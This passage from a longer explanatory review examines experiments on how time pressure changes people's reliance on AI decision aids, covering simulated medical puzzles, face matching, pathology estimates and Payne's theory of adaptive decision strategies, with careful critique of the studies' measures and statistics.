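| Not enough | 30.7% | 41.0% | 10.3 |
| Just enough | 35.4% | 54.9% | 19.6 |
| More than enough | 36.1% | 64.7% | 28.6 |

The paper's abstract gives the smallest and largest gains as 6 and 32 per cent, but the figures above come from the counts in its results. When participants felt short of time, they were less likely to correct a wrong answer after searching and more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one. They may have found an article that seemed to settle the question and had no time to read further.

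The size of the difference is uncertain because the researchers grouped the answers by participants' ratings rather than by the time limits, which were assigned at random. The ratings also depended on how the search went. Someone who can't find the answer to a hard question is likely to feel that they needed more time, even if they had nine minutes, so the ratings would partly be a result of failure. Comparing the 3-, 6- and 9-minute limits would have avoided this problem. The researchers also left out 85 answers for which participants had not searched, so the results do not cover people who skipped the search.

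With these reservations, the experiment suggests that time pressure makes an aid much less useful if people have to read it. A ready-made recommendation keeps more of its value, as Rieger and Manzey found with their medical images, because people can benefit from it without looking at the evidence. Van der Vegt and colleagues suggest that designers give busy clinicians information faster, for example by summarizing search results. A summary would save reading time, but a clinician with three minutes would have to decide whether to spend any of that time checking the summary against the articles.

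## How much accuracy do people with AI assistance give up for speed?

People save the most time with a recommendation when they don't check it, but they then also accept its mistakes. Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, measured both time and accuracy in two experiments, with settings such as emergency rooms in mind, where doctors have to be both quick and right. In the second experiment, people who saw an AI recommendation from the start worked nearly twice as fast under time pressure and scored only slightly lower, but they accepted considerably more of the AI's mistakes.

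### Prescribing medicine to aliens

Participants acted as doctors to a series of sick aliens, choosing one medicine for each based on its symptoms and its own set of treatment rules. In one puzzle, the alien is thirsty, vomiting and bloated, and has a migraine and brain fog. Under one rule, brain fog leads to low blood pressure. Under another, an alien with a migraine, thirst, bloating and low blood pressure can take tranquilizers. Vitamins also work but address fewer symptoms, so tranquilizers score 1, vitamins 0.5, and every other medicine 0. "Accuracy" in these experiments is the average score.

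The researchers simulated the AI, which recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, a valid but inferior one 20 per cent, and a wrong one 20 per cent. Anyone who accepted every recommendation would therefore score 0.70 on average. Each recommendation came with a short reason, such as the alien's low blood pressure. Participants could check the reason quickly, but had to work through the other rules to find out whether a better medicine existed. Finding out took much more work on about half of the puzzles, although these looked much like the easy ones.

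A hurried participant could therefore check a recommended medicine, find it valid, and still miss a better one. Swaroop and colleagues count both this and accepting a wrong medicine as overreliance, so their overreliance rate includes some people who checked but stopped too early.

Some participants had no AI. Others had it in the advice-first order, the advice-after order, or a random mix of advice-first, advice-after and unaided puzzles. The researchers created time pressure with two timers. One showed how much of the session remained. The other counted down a suggested 60 seconds for each alien, turned orange with 10 seconds left and red at zero, and then continued into negative numbers. Participants in the advice-after order got another 20 seconds to reconsider after seeing the recommendation.

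Participants could take longer than 60 seconds on a puzzle without losing it. Those without timers also had to treat as many aliens as they could in a session of fixed length, so they may have felt some pressure too. The experiments compare people who could see the time running out with those who couldn't.

### Switching the timers on and off

In the first experiment, 159 people worked through four five-minute blocks, with the timers on in every other block. In the advice-first order, the timers cut the average time per alien from 48 to 39 seconds, while the average score fell from 0.74 to 0.72. Overreliance rose from 51 to 56 per cent, but this difference could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.13). In the advice-after order, the average time fell from 65 to 56 seconds and the score stayed at 0.75.

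The effect of the timers lasted after the researchers removed them. Participants who started without timers were significantly faster in their second untimed block, which followed a timed block, than in their first. Their untimed work had become more like their timed work, which would shrink any difference between the two conditions. The same may have happened in the luggage experiments that tested each person at both speeds.

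Practice could also have made them faster, since nobody had seen these puzzles before, but the second experiment suggests that practice doesn't fully explain their speed. Participants in that experiment who never saw a timer also worked for 20 minutes, but they averaged 76 seconds per alien in the advice-first order, compared with 48 seconds in the untimed blocks of the first experiment. The short blocks may also have hurried people. A group that worked through four short blocks without ever seeing a timer would have separated these explanations.

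### Separate groups with and without timers

For the second experiment, Swaroop and colleagues recruited 316 new participants and assigned each to work with or without timers for a single 20-minute session.

| Assistance | Score, no timers | Score, timers | Seconds, no timers | Seconds, timers | Overreliance, no timers | Overreliance, timers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.51 | 86 | 44 | – | – |
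| Advice-first | 0.77 | 0.74 | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
| Advice-after | 0.79 | 0.76 | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |
| Mixture | 0.73 | 0.73 | 76 | 54 | 50% | 44% |

Without timers, the three groups with AI did not differ reliably in score, speed or overreliance. With timers, the advice-first group became the fastest, at about the same score as the other two. Its overreliance was 18 percentage points higher than the untimed advice-first group's (p = 0.008), and higher than the other two timed groups'. The advice-after group's suggested time included an extra 20 seconds for reconsidering, which may partly explain why it was slower.

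With timers, the advice-first score fell by only 0.03, though given the uncertainty in the averages, the true loss could be anywhere from almost zero to about 0.07. People without AI lost 0.15, but this group was about half the size of the others, and unaided participants in the first experiment showed no such loss, scoring 0.58 without timers and 0.59 with them. The second experiment at least suggests that a recommendation can prevent much of the accuracy loss caused by hurrying, as Rieger and Manzey found with simulated medical images.

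The score hardly changed when overreliance rose by 18 points because the rise affected few puzzles. In 100 puzzles, the AI makes about 40 wrong or inferior recommendations, so the participant accepts about seven more of them. If these were all valid but inferior medicines, and the participant would otherwise have found the best one, the average score would fall by less than 0.04. If they were all wrong medicines, it would fall by about 0.07. People who accept more recommendations also accept more good ones, which makes up for some of the loss. An employer who looked only at average accuracy would hardly notice the change, even though the staff were catching far fewer mistakes.

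Swaroop and colleagues also used the groups with a mixture of assistance to test whether people rely on advice more when they rarely get it, called a scarcity effect. Without timers, people who saw advice first on only some of the puzzles followed more of the AI's mistakes on those puzzles than people who saw advice first on every puzzle. With timers, there was no reliable difference. The researchers suggest that time pressure had already raised overreliance and scarcity did not raise it further.

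### What the saved time is worth

One way to combine speed and accuracy is to divide the average score by the average time. In the first experiment, advice-first participants without timers averaged a score of 0.74 in 48 seconds, or about 0.93 points per minute. With timers, they averaged 0.72 in 39 seconds, or about 1.11 points per minute.

| Assistance | Experiment 1, no timers | Experiment 1, timers | Experiment 2, no timers | Experiment 2, timers |
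|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Advice-first | 0.93 | 1.11 | 0.61 | 1.08 |
| Advice-after | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.83 |

These figures are approximate because they use group averages. They show that hurrying raised output with every kind of assistance, and that in the second experiment, participants who saw the advice first gained the most. Without time pressure in that experiment, the order of advice made almost no difference to output.

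But points per minute is a poor target for an organisation that cares about mistakes, because it would favour not checking at all, even with an AI that gives flawed advice 40 per cent of the time. Someone who accepted every recommendation without reading the puzzle would score an average of 0.70 points per alien. At five seconds per alien, they would earn 8.4 points per minute, far more than any participant group earned.

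Whether hurrying is worthwhile also depends on how many cases are waiting. At the untimed advice-first pace in the second experiment, a person would treat about 47 aliens in an hour, earning 36 points and missing 11. At the timed pace they would treat 88, earning 65 points and missing 23. If all 88 aliens need treatment within the hour, a person who hurries earns 28 or 29 more points and misses 12 more. Hurrying is then worthwhile unless a missed point does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as an earned point does good. If only 47 aliens are waiting, hurrying lowers the total score by one to two points and frees 28 minutes. A hospital could use those minutes for a second look at the difficult cases, or could give the doctor more patients.

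### Heavy and light reliers

These averages combine people who used the AI very differently. Swaroop and colleagues split participants into two equal groups: heavy reliers, who followed flawed recommendations more often, and light reliers, who followed them less often. In the second experiment, a participant's group in the first ten minutes predicted their group in the last ten, with or without timers. Light reliers scored higher than both people without AI and the AI alone, whether or not they saw timers. Heavy reliers did not outscore both in any AI-assisted condition.

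Part of this difference comes from how reliance was defined, because following flawed recommendations lowers a person's score. The researchers reduced this problem by sorting people on their behavior in the first ten minutes and comparing their scores from the last ten. Light reliers still scored higher than the AI alone in every group. They also scored higher than people without AI in all groups but one, where the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06).

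Consistency over 20 minutes does not show that heavy reliance is part of someone's character, because participants who understood the rules better would have caught more mistakes in both halves of the session. Participants also answered short questionnaires on their personality, how much they enjoy thinking hard, and how well they work under time pressure, but none of the answers reliably predicted overreliance. In the first experiment, people's behaviour in the opening block predicted their later overreliance only if that block had timers, which suggests that people can change.

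People who relied heavily on the AI were apparently faster as well, but the published statistics are hard to interpret. The paper reports a correlation between overreliance and response time of −0.04 with timers (p = 0.0008) and −0.02 without (p < 0.0001). With about 138 people, a correlation of −0.04 could easily arise by chance (p of about 0.64), and a p-value of 0.0008 would require a correlation of about −0.28. The printed numbers may be regression slopes, which depend on the units of time. The negative sign fits the idea that people who rely heavily on the AI answer sooner, but the strength of the relationship can't be determined from these numbers.

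If people do differ consistently, a system could identify who tends to accept its mistakes and adjust how it presents advice. Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025) pursue this approach in *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*.

### Time to look and time to reconsider

When people receive advice after giving a first answer, they need time to form that answer and then to decide whether to change it. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, limited the time for each step separately. Their participants did spatial reasoning tasks and estimated how many items they saw.

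Participants were more likely to follow the AI when they had longer to make the final decision. The effect of giving them less time for their first answer varied by task. They tended to stick to their first answers.

In the result about final decisions, people deferred less to the AI when hurried. Suppose someone counts 40 birds in a photograph, and the AI then suggests 60. Keeping the 40 takes no further effort, but changing it sensibly requires working out how they could have missed 20 birds. With two seconds to respond, they will probably keep their answer. If the AI instead suggests 60 before they have counted anything, the easiest way to meet a deadline is to accept it.

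Shortening the time people see the photograph works differently, because people who know they only glanced at it may welcome help. But they may not realise how poor their count is, or a glance may be nearly as good as a long look for that task. This could explain why the effect of shorter viewing varied between tasks.

Hua and colleagues limited only the time people had to look. The timers in the alien experiments also hurried people when they reconsidered, so the small rise in advice-after overreliance, from 36 to 44 per cent, could combine two opposing effects. People might have started with worse answers and been more open to correction, but also had less time to think about it.

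### Other tasks that measure both time and accuracy

Similar trade-offs appear in studies where people classify images or texts. In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025) gave 180 people five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted pictures. For each picture, participants could accept the AI's answer or take longer to solve it themselves. The researchers varied how they paid participants. One group earned a fixed amount for each correct answer. A second group earned less for a correct answer, plus a bonus if they had solved the picture themselves. A third group could earn the bonus only on pictures where the AI was less confident.

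The third group was the most accurate, at 65.3 per cent, compared with 64.3 per cent under ordinary pay. But it completed fewer pictures, 23.6 on average instead of 25.4. Multiplying these averages gives about 15.4 correct pictures per person in the third group and 16.3 under ordinary pay. Holstein and colleagues describe the targeted bonus as an improvement in performance, which is true of accuracy per picture, but a manager with a backlog might prefer ordinary pay because it produced more correct answers in total.

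The group with a bonus on every picture was the least accurate, at 63.2 per cent, but completed the most pictures, 26.9. It rarely accepted the AI's answer directly, but many participants clicked to solve the picture themselves and then entered the AI's answer anyway, some of them to collect the bonus. This made them look independent but took little extra thought, which probably helps explain their speed.

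Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, varied the time pressure directly. They asked 302 people whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, using the advice-after order. In the timed condition, a correct answer earned a 50-cent bonus only if participants gave it within 30 seconds. They took about 20 seconds per review, compared with about 30 when the bonus had no time limit, and their accuracy was slightly lower.

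These participants worked faster than the time limit required, as did the people in the alien experiments, who averaged 41 seconds when the suggested time was 60. Haduong and Smith attribute the lower accuracy to rushing and note that people had time to spare. If they are right, an organisation could recover some accuracy by persuading staff to use the time they already have.

The hotel study is a poor measure of how much accuracy people lose by hurrying when they have a useful aid. People judge these reviews correctly about 55 per cent of the time, hardly better than guessing. The researchers' software was right on 86 per cent of reviews in testing, but they chose the study's reviews so that its advice was right on exactly half. Participants who accepted all the advice would therefore be right only half the time, so there was little accuracy to lose.

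Taking longer doesn't always improve accuracy. When participants stood to lose 80 cents for each wrong answer about a review, they spent 40 per cent longer on their first answers, but their accuracy hardly changed. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a similar result without this kind of time pressure. People who read the most persuasive AI-written explanations took much longer to respond than the other groups, but their decisions were not meaningfully more accurate. Timing started only once the whole explanation had appeared, so the difference was not simply the time needed to display a longer text. Participants may have spent the extra time rereading the AI's argument instead of examining the case.

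In most experiments on time pressure, the researchers simulate the aid or choose the cases so that the aid is right a fixed share of the time. How much accuracy people lose by hurrying depends heavily on that share. An 18-point rise in overreliance means that people accept about seven more flawed recommendations in every 100 alien puzzles, but it would mean only about one more in every 100 if the aid were right 95 per cent of the time.

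The simulated AI in the alien experiments was also as likely to be wrong on an easy puzzle as on a hard one, so participants could not learn where to expect mistakes and slow down there. If a real aid makes most of its mistakes on cases that staff can recognise as difficult, they could hurry through the rest and lose less accuracy than these experiments suggest. They could lose more by hurrying through cases that look routine if that is where the aid makes its mistakes.

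## Do hurried people accept more of the aid's mistakes?

In the second alien experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, the advice-first group followed more flawed recommendations with timers than without. Raees and Papangelis describe reliance as appropriate when people can tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference, and the group seems to have lost some of that ability under time pressure. If people kept it when they hurried, they could follow an aid more often without accepting more of its mistakes.

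Two other studies, one of face matching and one of pathologists, found that people relied on the aid more under time pressure, but found no clear increase in the mistakes they accepted from it. Both recorded few cases in which wrong advice changed a correct answer, and both used measures of reliance that poor first answers can distort.

### Face pairs shown for 2, 5 or 10 seconds

Hua and colleagues recruited 129 members of the public online and showed them 78 pairs of unfamiliar faces, a third each for 2, 5 and 10 seconds. Half the pairs showed the same person. Participants answered "same" or "different" and chose one of three levels of confidence. They then saw the system's decision and answered again. Hua (2023) had used the same procedure and viewing times in an honours thesis with 56 participants.

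The verdicts came from a real face-matching network that had classified every pair correctly. The researchers reversed six of its verdicts, so that at each viewing time the system accepted one impostor and rejected one genuine match. This lowered its accuracy to 92.3 per cent. They chose pairs that were hard for the network to classify, which made the mistakes more realistic than random ones.

| Time to look | First answers right | Final answers right | Answers changed | Relative fall in accuracy after wrong advice |
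|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 14.8% | 31.1% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 17.0% | 45.3% |
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 17.7% | 44.4% |

The figures for first answers were calculated from averages in the paper. As Hua and colleagues had predicted, the system helped most at the shortest viewing time, raising accuracy by about 15 points at 2 seconds and 12 at 10. Participants also changed more answers at 2 and 5 seconds than at 10. Wrong advice lowered accuracy at every viewing time, but the drop did not differ reliably between them (p = 0.29), although the researchers had predicted that hurried participants would accept more of the system's mistakes.

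The last column gives the fall as a share of the correct first answers. At 2 seconds, participants lost about 44 of every 100 correct first answers after wrong advice, compared with 31 at 10 seconds. This share is essentially the narrow overreliance rate, which counts only cases where the person and the aid first disagreed. The 13-point difference could be due to chance.

The broad rate, which counts every mistake in the final answers, is less reassuring. On the pairs where the system was wrong, accuracy across first and final answers was significantly lower when participants had less time to look. Accuracy also fell more after advice at 2 and 5 seconds than at 10, so final accuracy must have been lower too. More of the system's mistakes therefore ended up in the final answers, partly because hurried participants had already made the same mistakes themselves. Hua and colleagues' conclusion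 that time pressure did not increase the acceptance of errors is about the additional harm from the advice, and a border agency would still have more wrong decisions when its staff were hurried.

Participants changed 138 of their 774 answers on these pairs. Together with the relative falls in accuracy, this implies that they were right on a little under half of the pairs before the advice and just over a quarter afterwards. Their final answers repeated about seven in ten of the system's mistakes, and in most of those cases they had made the same mistake before seeing its verdict. Human review adds little protection when the reviewer and the system tend to misjudge the same faces.

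These results come from the second of two preregistered experiments, meaning the researchers recorded their plans before collecting data. The first, which used easier faces, produced no significant effects despite a large sample, so the two experiments together are weaker evidence for greater reliance than the second alone.

### Why hurrying increases switching

Hurried people get more of their first answers wrong, so they have more chances to switch to an accurate aid's answer, and switching can rise for that reason alone. In an invented example, an officer judges 1,000 pairs of faces with an aid that is right on 920. Working alone, the officer is right on 75 per cent of pairs when unhurried and 65 per cent when hurried, and these rates are the same whether the aid is right or wrong. At either speed, the officer switches to the aid's answer in half of all disagreements.

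| | Unhurried | Hurried |
|---|---|---|
| Officer wrong at first, aid right | 230 | 322 |
| Wrong answers corrected | 115 | 161 |
| Officer right at first, aid wrong | 60 | 52 |
| Right answers overturned | 30 | 26 |
| Switches as a share of all pairs | 14.5% | 18.7% |
| Aid's mistakes in the final answers | 50 of 80 | 54 of 80 |

The officer switches to the aid's answer more often when hurried, despite being no more willing to follow the aid. The aid also raises the officer's accuracy by 13.5 points under time pressure, but by only 8.5 points without it. More switching and a larger benefit from advice are therefore poor evidence that time pressure makes people more willing to follow an aid.

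When the aid is wrong, the distortion is in the opposite direction. A hurried officer has fewer correct answers to give up, so the number it overturns falls from 30 to 26. A study that reports overturned answers as a share of all cases could therefore miss a real increase in willingness to accept bad advice. The final answers still contain slightly more of the aid's mistakes, because the hurried officer has made more of the same mistakes independently.

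Dividing switches by disagreements gives a fairer comparison. Hua and colleagues' averages imply that participants disagreed with the system on roughly 32 per cent of pairs at 10 seconds and 36 per cent at 2 seconds, and gave in on roughly 46 and 50 per cent of those disagreements. Extra disagreements would account for about half of the rise in switching. The rest would come from participants giving in slightly more often when they disagreed, which could be due to chance. The data are public, so anyone could calculate the exact rates.

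Another measure is the share of initial disagreements that end in a correct answer. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) describes it as less dependent on people's initial accuracy than the usual overreliance rate. Hua and colleagues' participants scored about 50 per cent. They would have scored about 90 per cent by always switching to the system's answer, because the system was right in roughly nine out of ten disagreements. The measure still depends somewhat on people's first answers. If the officer in the example always switched to the aid's answer, hurried or not, the score would still be 79 per cent when unhurried and 86 per cent when hurried.

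### How confidence affects switching

Hua and colleagues also looked at whether participants changed answers more often when they were less sure of them.

| Confidence in first answer | Changed after right advice | Changed after wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Guess | 30% | 33% |
| Probably | 16% | 15.4% |
| Definitely | 6.7% | 6.7% |

Participants had some ability to resist wrong advice, though not much. The percentages above do not show this because they include all trials at each confidence level, even those where the participant already agreed with the system and had no reason to change. Participants disagreed with the system on about a third of the pairs when it was right and a little under half when it was wrong, so they gave in to right advice in about 49 per cent of disagreements and to wrong advice in about 40 per cent.

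Counting only disagreements also makes people look much more willing to defer to the system. When the system was right and they were wrong, participants switched roughly 70 per cent of the time if they had been guessing, 45 per cent if they had answered "probably" and 28 per cent if they had answered "definitely".

Confidence was similar at all three viewing times, even though first answers were less accurate after a short look. Participants may not have realised how much the short look had harmed their judgement. If so, they had little reason to give the system more weight, which could explain why their willingness to defer to it rose so little.

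### Pathologists with a 10-second countdown

Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Twenty-five were pathologists, and just over half the group had more than 15 years' experience. The experts first worked alone, then saw the same images again at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate. The AI was a real model that was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the others.

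In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024), half of the images in each round came with a 10-second countdown. The software blurred the image and the AI's estimate after three-quarters of that time. Participants could still answer after the countdown ended, so the timer limited how long they could study the image and the estimate but set no firm limit on how long they could think.

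To count overturned judgements, the researchers used the 25 per cent tumour-cell threshold for direct DNA sequencing, treating an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side as the true value. In 67 of the 560 aided estimates, the expert moved to the AI's side of the threshold. Twenty-nine of these changes corrected a mistake, while 38 replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one. On average, however, the AI's advice brought the experts' estimates closer to the true values.

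The 38 overturned judgements make up about 7 per cent of the aided estimates. Nineteen occurred with the timer and 19 without it, so time pressure did not make them more frequent. But the experts may have made fewer correct judgements that could be overturned when hurried, since their unaided estimates were off by an average of 15.3 points with the timer and 13.6 without. If, for example, the experts were right and the AI wrong on 60 untimed estimates and 50 timed ones, the overturned judgements would be 32 per cent of those untimed cases and 38 per cent of the timed ones. The papers do not give the actual numbers of such cases.

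The errors were larger under time pressure. In the overturned cases, the final estimate was off by an average of 27.8 points with the timer and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure seemed to make automation bias more severe, but no more frequent. They did not test the difference in error size because they had so few cases. Judging from the spread of the errors, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in five. The AI may also have made larger mistakes on the images where hurried experts followed it.

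A larger error does not always have worse consequences. If a sample contains too few tumour cells for the test, overestimating them can lead doctors to trust a falsely negative result, whether the estimate is 10 points too high or 40.

### Did the experts rely on the AI more?

Average reliance, measured by the normalised weight of advice, rose from 0.48 without the timer to 0.54 with it (p = 0.017). An expert whose first estimate was 20 points below the AI's, and who moved towards it, would move about one point further with the timer.

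This measure can rise even if experts ignore the AI, because it counts movement both toward and away from the AI's estimate. Suppose an expert first estimates 40 per cent and ignores the AI's estimate of 60. If an unhurried second estimate is equally likely to be 36 or 44, the average reliance score is 0.17. If hurrying makes the second estimate less consistent, and it is equally likely to be 32 or 48, the average score is 0.31. The countdown may have raised the experts' scores in this way.

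Rosbach and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that treated each final estimate as a weighted combination of the expert's first estimate and the AI's. The AI's weight was 0.41 without the timer and 0.48 with it, while the weight of the expert's own estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. This method accounts for the direction in which experts changed their estimates, but hurried first estimates can still distort the weights. If those estimates are less consistent, they will predict the expert's later opinion less well and receive a lower weight. The researchers did not report testing whether the weights differed between conditions.

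More importantly, neither analysis shows whether time pressure increased reliance on bad advice. The AI's weight was 0.74 when the AI was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate and 0.30 when it was further away, so the experts apparently gave good advice more weight. Some of this difference would appear even without the AI, since a careful second estimate tends to be closer to the truth. Dividing these cases by time pressure would have given a more direct answer, but the researchers did not do this.

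*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* comes closer. The analysis looked at confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. It covered cases where the expert's first estimate, the AI's estimate and the final estimate all erred in the same direction, and the final one was more than five points off. For every additional 10 points between the AI's estimate and the expert's first, the final estimate was 6.5 points further from the AI's without the timer and 5.6 points further with it.

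Rosbach and colleagues interpret this as weaker confirmation bias under time pressure, because the experts' acceptance of advice depended less on whether it resembled their first estimate. The same result would also mean that the experts moved about 44 per cent of the way toward the AI's estimate with the timer and 35 per cent without it, which fits greater acceptance of bad advice. But the researchers selected cases partly by how wrong the final estimate was, so cases in which an expert followed bad advice were more likely to be included. They again reported no test of the difference between the timed and untimed results.

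The three papers on the pathology findings all analyse one experiment with the same 28 people and 20 images, so their agreement does not count as replication. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) reported the first results on overturned judgements. Both 2024 papers give average reliance as 0.49 without the timer and 0.55 with it. These figures are slightly above those in the 2026 paper, probably because it left out estimates for which the measure was undefined.

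### Which experiments find more accepted mistakes?

The clearest increase came in the second alien experiment, where participants saw the advice with the puzzle, separate groups worked with and without timers, and 40 per cent of the recommendations were flawed. In the face-matching and pathology studies, each participant worked at every speed and gave a judgement before seeing the advice, and there were few changes from right to wrong. The increase was only marginal in the alien advice-after group. This suggests that the order matters, but these comparisons cannot separate its effect from that of the other differences. Tatasciore and Loft's hurried participants also judged advice less accurately, but that result combines accepting wrong advice with rejecting right advice.

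Evidence from people who choose to decide quickly is weaker. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants who took longer were more likely to keep a correct answer when the AI was wrong, but also more likely to reject the AI when it was right. If taking longer caused both results, a deadline would make people accept more of both good and bad advice. But the study did not control decision time, so people may have taken longer because they noticed that they disagreed with the AI and were deciding whether to overrule it.

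### How many mistakes would settle the question?

Hua and colleagues had 258 answers to wrong advice at each viewing time, two from each participant, but participants had been right at first on only about 115 of them. The 13-point difference between 2 and 10 seconds therefore amounts to roughly 10 to 15 changed answers. All the wrong advice concerned the same six pairs of faces. The researchers rotated the pairs between viewing times so that an unusual pair would not favour one viewing time, but six pairs provide limited evidence about other faces.

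The table estimates how many mistakes an experiment would need for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. It assumes that people are right at first in 45 per cent of the cases where the aid is wrong, about the same as in Hua and colleagues' experiment.

| Correct first answers overturned, unhurried and hurried | Correct first answers needed at each speed | Answers to wrong advice needed at each speed |
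|---|---|---|
| 31% and 44% | about 220 | about 480 |
| 35% and 45% | about 375 | about 830 |
| 40% and 45% | about 1,530 | about 3,400 |

These figures assume that all answers are independent. Testing the same people at both speeds could reduce the number of answers needed, but the number could rise if answers from the same person, or about the same image, are very similar. Even so, Hua and colleagues would have needed nearly twice as many answers to wrong advice to have a good chance of confirming a difference as large as the one they observed.

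Researchers could detect a 10-point difference by showing 83 people ten of the aid's mistakes at each speed, or 415 people two at each speed. If the aid is right 92.3 per cent of the time, each person would have to judge 260 face pairs to see ten mistakes at each speed. That would take more than an hour at the pace of Hua and colleagues' participants, and tiredness could affect the results. Recruiting more people would avoid long sessions, but the mistakes should cover many different faces. A less accurate aid would make more mistakes, but people might use it differently.

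*Beyond AI advice* (2026) estimates acceptance by comparing people who received advice with people who judged the same cases alone. An advice-first experiment could use the same method. Suppose an aid gives a wrong answer, and 40 per cent of unaided people give a different answer, but only 25 per cent of aided people do. The advice has changed the answers of 15 people in every 100, out of 40 whose answers it could have changed, so the acceptance rate is about 38 per cent.

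To measure the effect of time pressure this way, researchers would need hurried and unhurried groups both with and without the aid. Otherwise, they could mistake errors people made on their own in a hurry for acceptance of the aid's mistakes. They would also need to leave out cases where every unaided person agreed with the aid. *Beyond AI advice* counts acceptance in such cases as zero, although nobody had an answer to change. Hurried people agree unanimously less often, so they would have fewer of these zeros, and acceptance could appear to rise under time pressure when it had not.

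## Why does a deadline push people towards advice?

Accepting a recommendation takes a second or two, while checking it can take a minute. The simplest explanation for greater reliance under time pressure is therefore that people choose the method that gives the best answer in the time they have, and a short deadline rules out most methods except accepting the advice. Alternatively, hurried people might start from the advice and stop thinking too soon, or need less evidence to agree with it than to disagree. Stress might also narrow their attention, or they might doubt their own answers. Employers have reason to care which explanation is right because it affects whether reliance will fall again once staff have more time.

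### Choosing how to decide

Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986) proposed in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* that people know several strategies for making a choice and select one by weighing its likely accuracy against the effort it takes. They published the work as a journal article in 1988 and returned to this trade-off in a book, *The Adaptive Decision Maker* (1993).

Suppose a manager has to choose one of four job candidates, each with a score for leadership, creativity, experience and motivation. In a full weighted comparison, the manager multiplies each score by the importance of that quality, adds up each candidate's results, and picks the highest total. A much quicker strategy is to pick whoever scores highest on the most important quality. Another is elimination by aspects, in which the manager drops every candidate who falls below a minimum on the most important quality,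 then repeats this with the next quality until one remains.

To compare the effort these strategies take, Payne and his colleagues broke them down into elementary information processes. These are small mental operations such as reading a score, comparing two scores, adding, multiplying, or dropping a candidate. The more operations a strategy needs, the more effort it takes.

Bettman, Johnson and Payne (1988), in *A Componential Analysis of Cognitive Effort in Choice*, checked whether these counts match the time people take. They trained seven adults to follow six strategies exactly on a computer that hid each score until the person moved the mouse to it. A model based on the number of each kind of operation explained 84 per cent of the variation in response times. On average, reading an item took 1.19 seconds, an addition 0.84, a multiplication 2.23, dropping something from consideration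 1.80, and a comparison 0.09. The last two figures are uncertain because strategies with many comparisons also had many eliminations.

### Four candidates, four qualities

Suppose the manager also has a decision aid that recommends one of the candidates. The table shows how many operations each of four ways of deciding takes, and about how long each would take at those speeds.

| Strategy | Operations | Total | Estimated time |
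|---|---|---|---|
| Full weighted comparison | 32 reads, 16 multiplications, 12 additions, 3 comparisons | 63 | 84 seconds |
| Best on the most important quality | 8 reads, 6 comparisons, 3 eliminations | 17 | 15 seconds |
| Check that the recommended candidate meets every minimum | 9 reads, 4 comparisons | 13 | 11 seconds |
| Take the aid's answer | 1 read | 1 | 1 second |

The full comparison needs 32 reads because the manager looks up both a score and its importance for each of four qualities in each of four candidates. People in the experiment took 77.5 seconds on average for a full comparison of this size, close to the estimate. They took 26.9 seconds to choose by the most important quality, probably in part because ties sent them on to a second quality.

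With 90 seconds, the manager can use any of the four strategies. Scoring one candidate fully takes about 21 seconds, so with 25 seconds the manager would barely have started on the second, but could still choose by the most important quality. With 12 seconds, the manager can check that the recommended candidate is acceptable, but not whether someone else is better. Participants in the alien experiments could make the same incomplete check, confirming that a medicine was valid but missing a better one. With five seconds, the manager can only take the aid's answer or guess.

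A manager would read the scores faster on an ordinary screen, without having to uncover them with a mouse. But accepting the advice would still take a small fraction of the time needed for any kind of checking.

### Which strategy wins when time is short

People who run out of time before finishing a strategy can still pick the best option found so far. Payne and colleagues simulated ten strategies to see how much accuracy each would lose when cut short. They ran thousands of choices among two, five or eight options, either with no limit or with a limit of 150, 100 or 50 operations. They scored accuracy from 0 (choosing at random) to 1 (always choosing the option with the highest weighted total).

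The table shows results for problems where some attributes mattered much more than others and one option could be worse than another on every attribute.

| Strategy | 150 operations | 100 operations | 50 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weighted comparison | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Best on the most important attribute | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Elimination by aspects | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Adding scores without weights | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.55 |

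The full comparison did worst under the tightest limit because it examines options one at a time and may run out of time before reaching the best one. The quicker strategies look at every option early on, even if they check only one attribute of each. No strategy was best for every kind of problem. When the attributes were about equally important, simply adding up the scores did best under the tightest limit, at 0.72.

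The simulation did not include a decision aid, but we can add a hypothetical one whose recommendations score 0.80 on the same scale. Accepting them takes hardly any operations, so the score stays at 0.80 however short the time. With 150 operations, people could do better by working through the problem themselves, but with 50, accepting the advice beats every other strategy in the table. An aid that scored 0.50 would be worse than elimination by aspects, even under the tightest limit.

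If people choose strategies in this way, a deadline should push them towards a good aid much more than towards a poor one, and should have little effect when they can do the task themselves in the time available. This would explain why Tunstall and Rice found less benefit from time pressure when targets were easy to find. This prediction depends on people knowing roughly how good the aid is, and someone who has just started using it may not. People also weigh effort, so some will accept advice even when they have time to improve on it.

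### Speeding up before changing strategy

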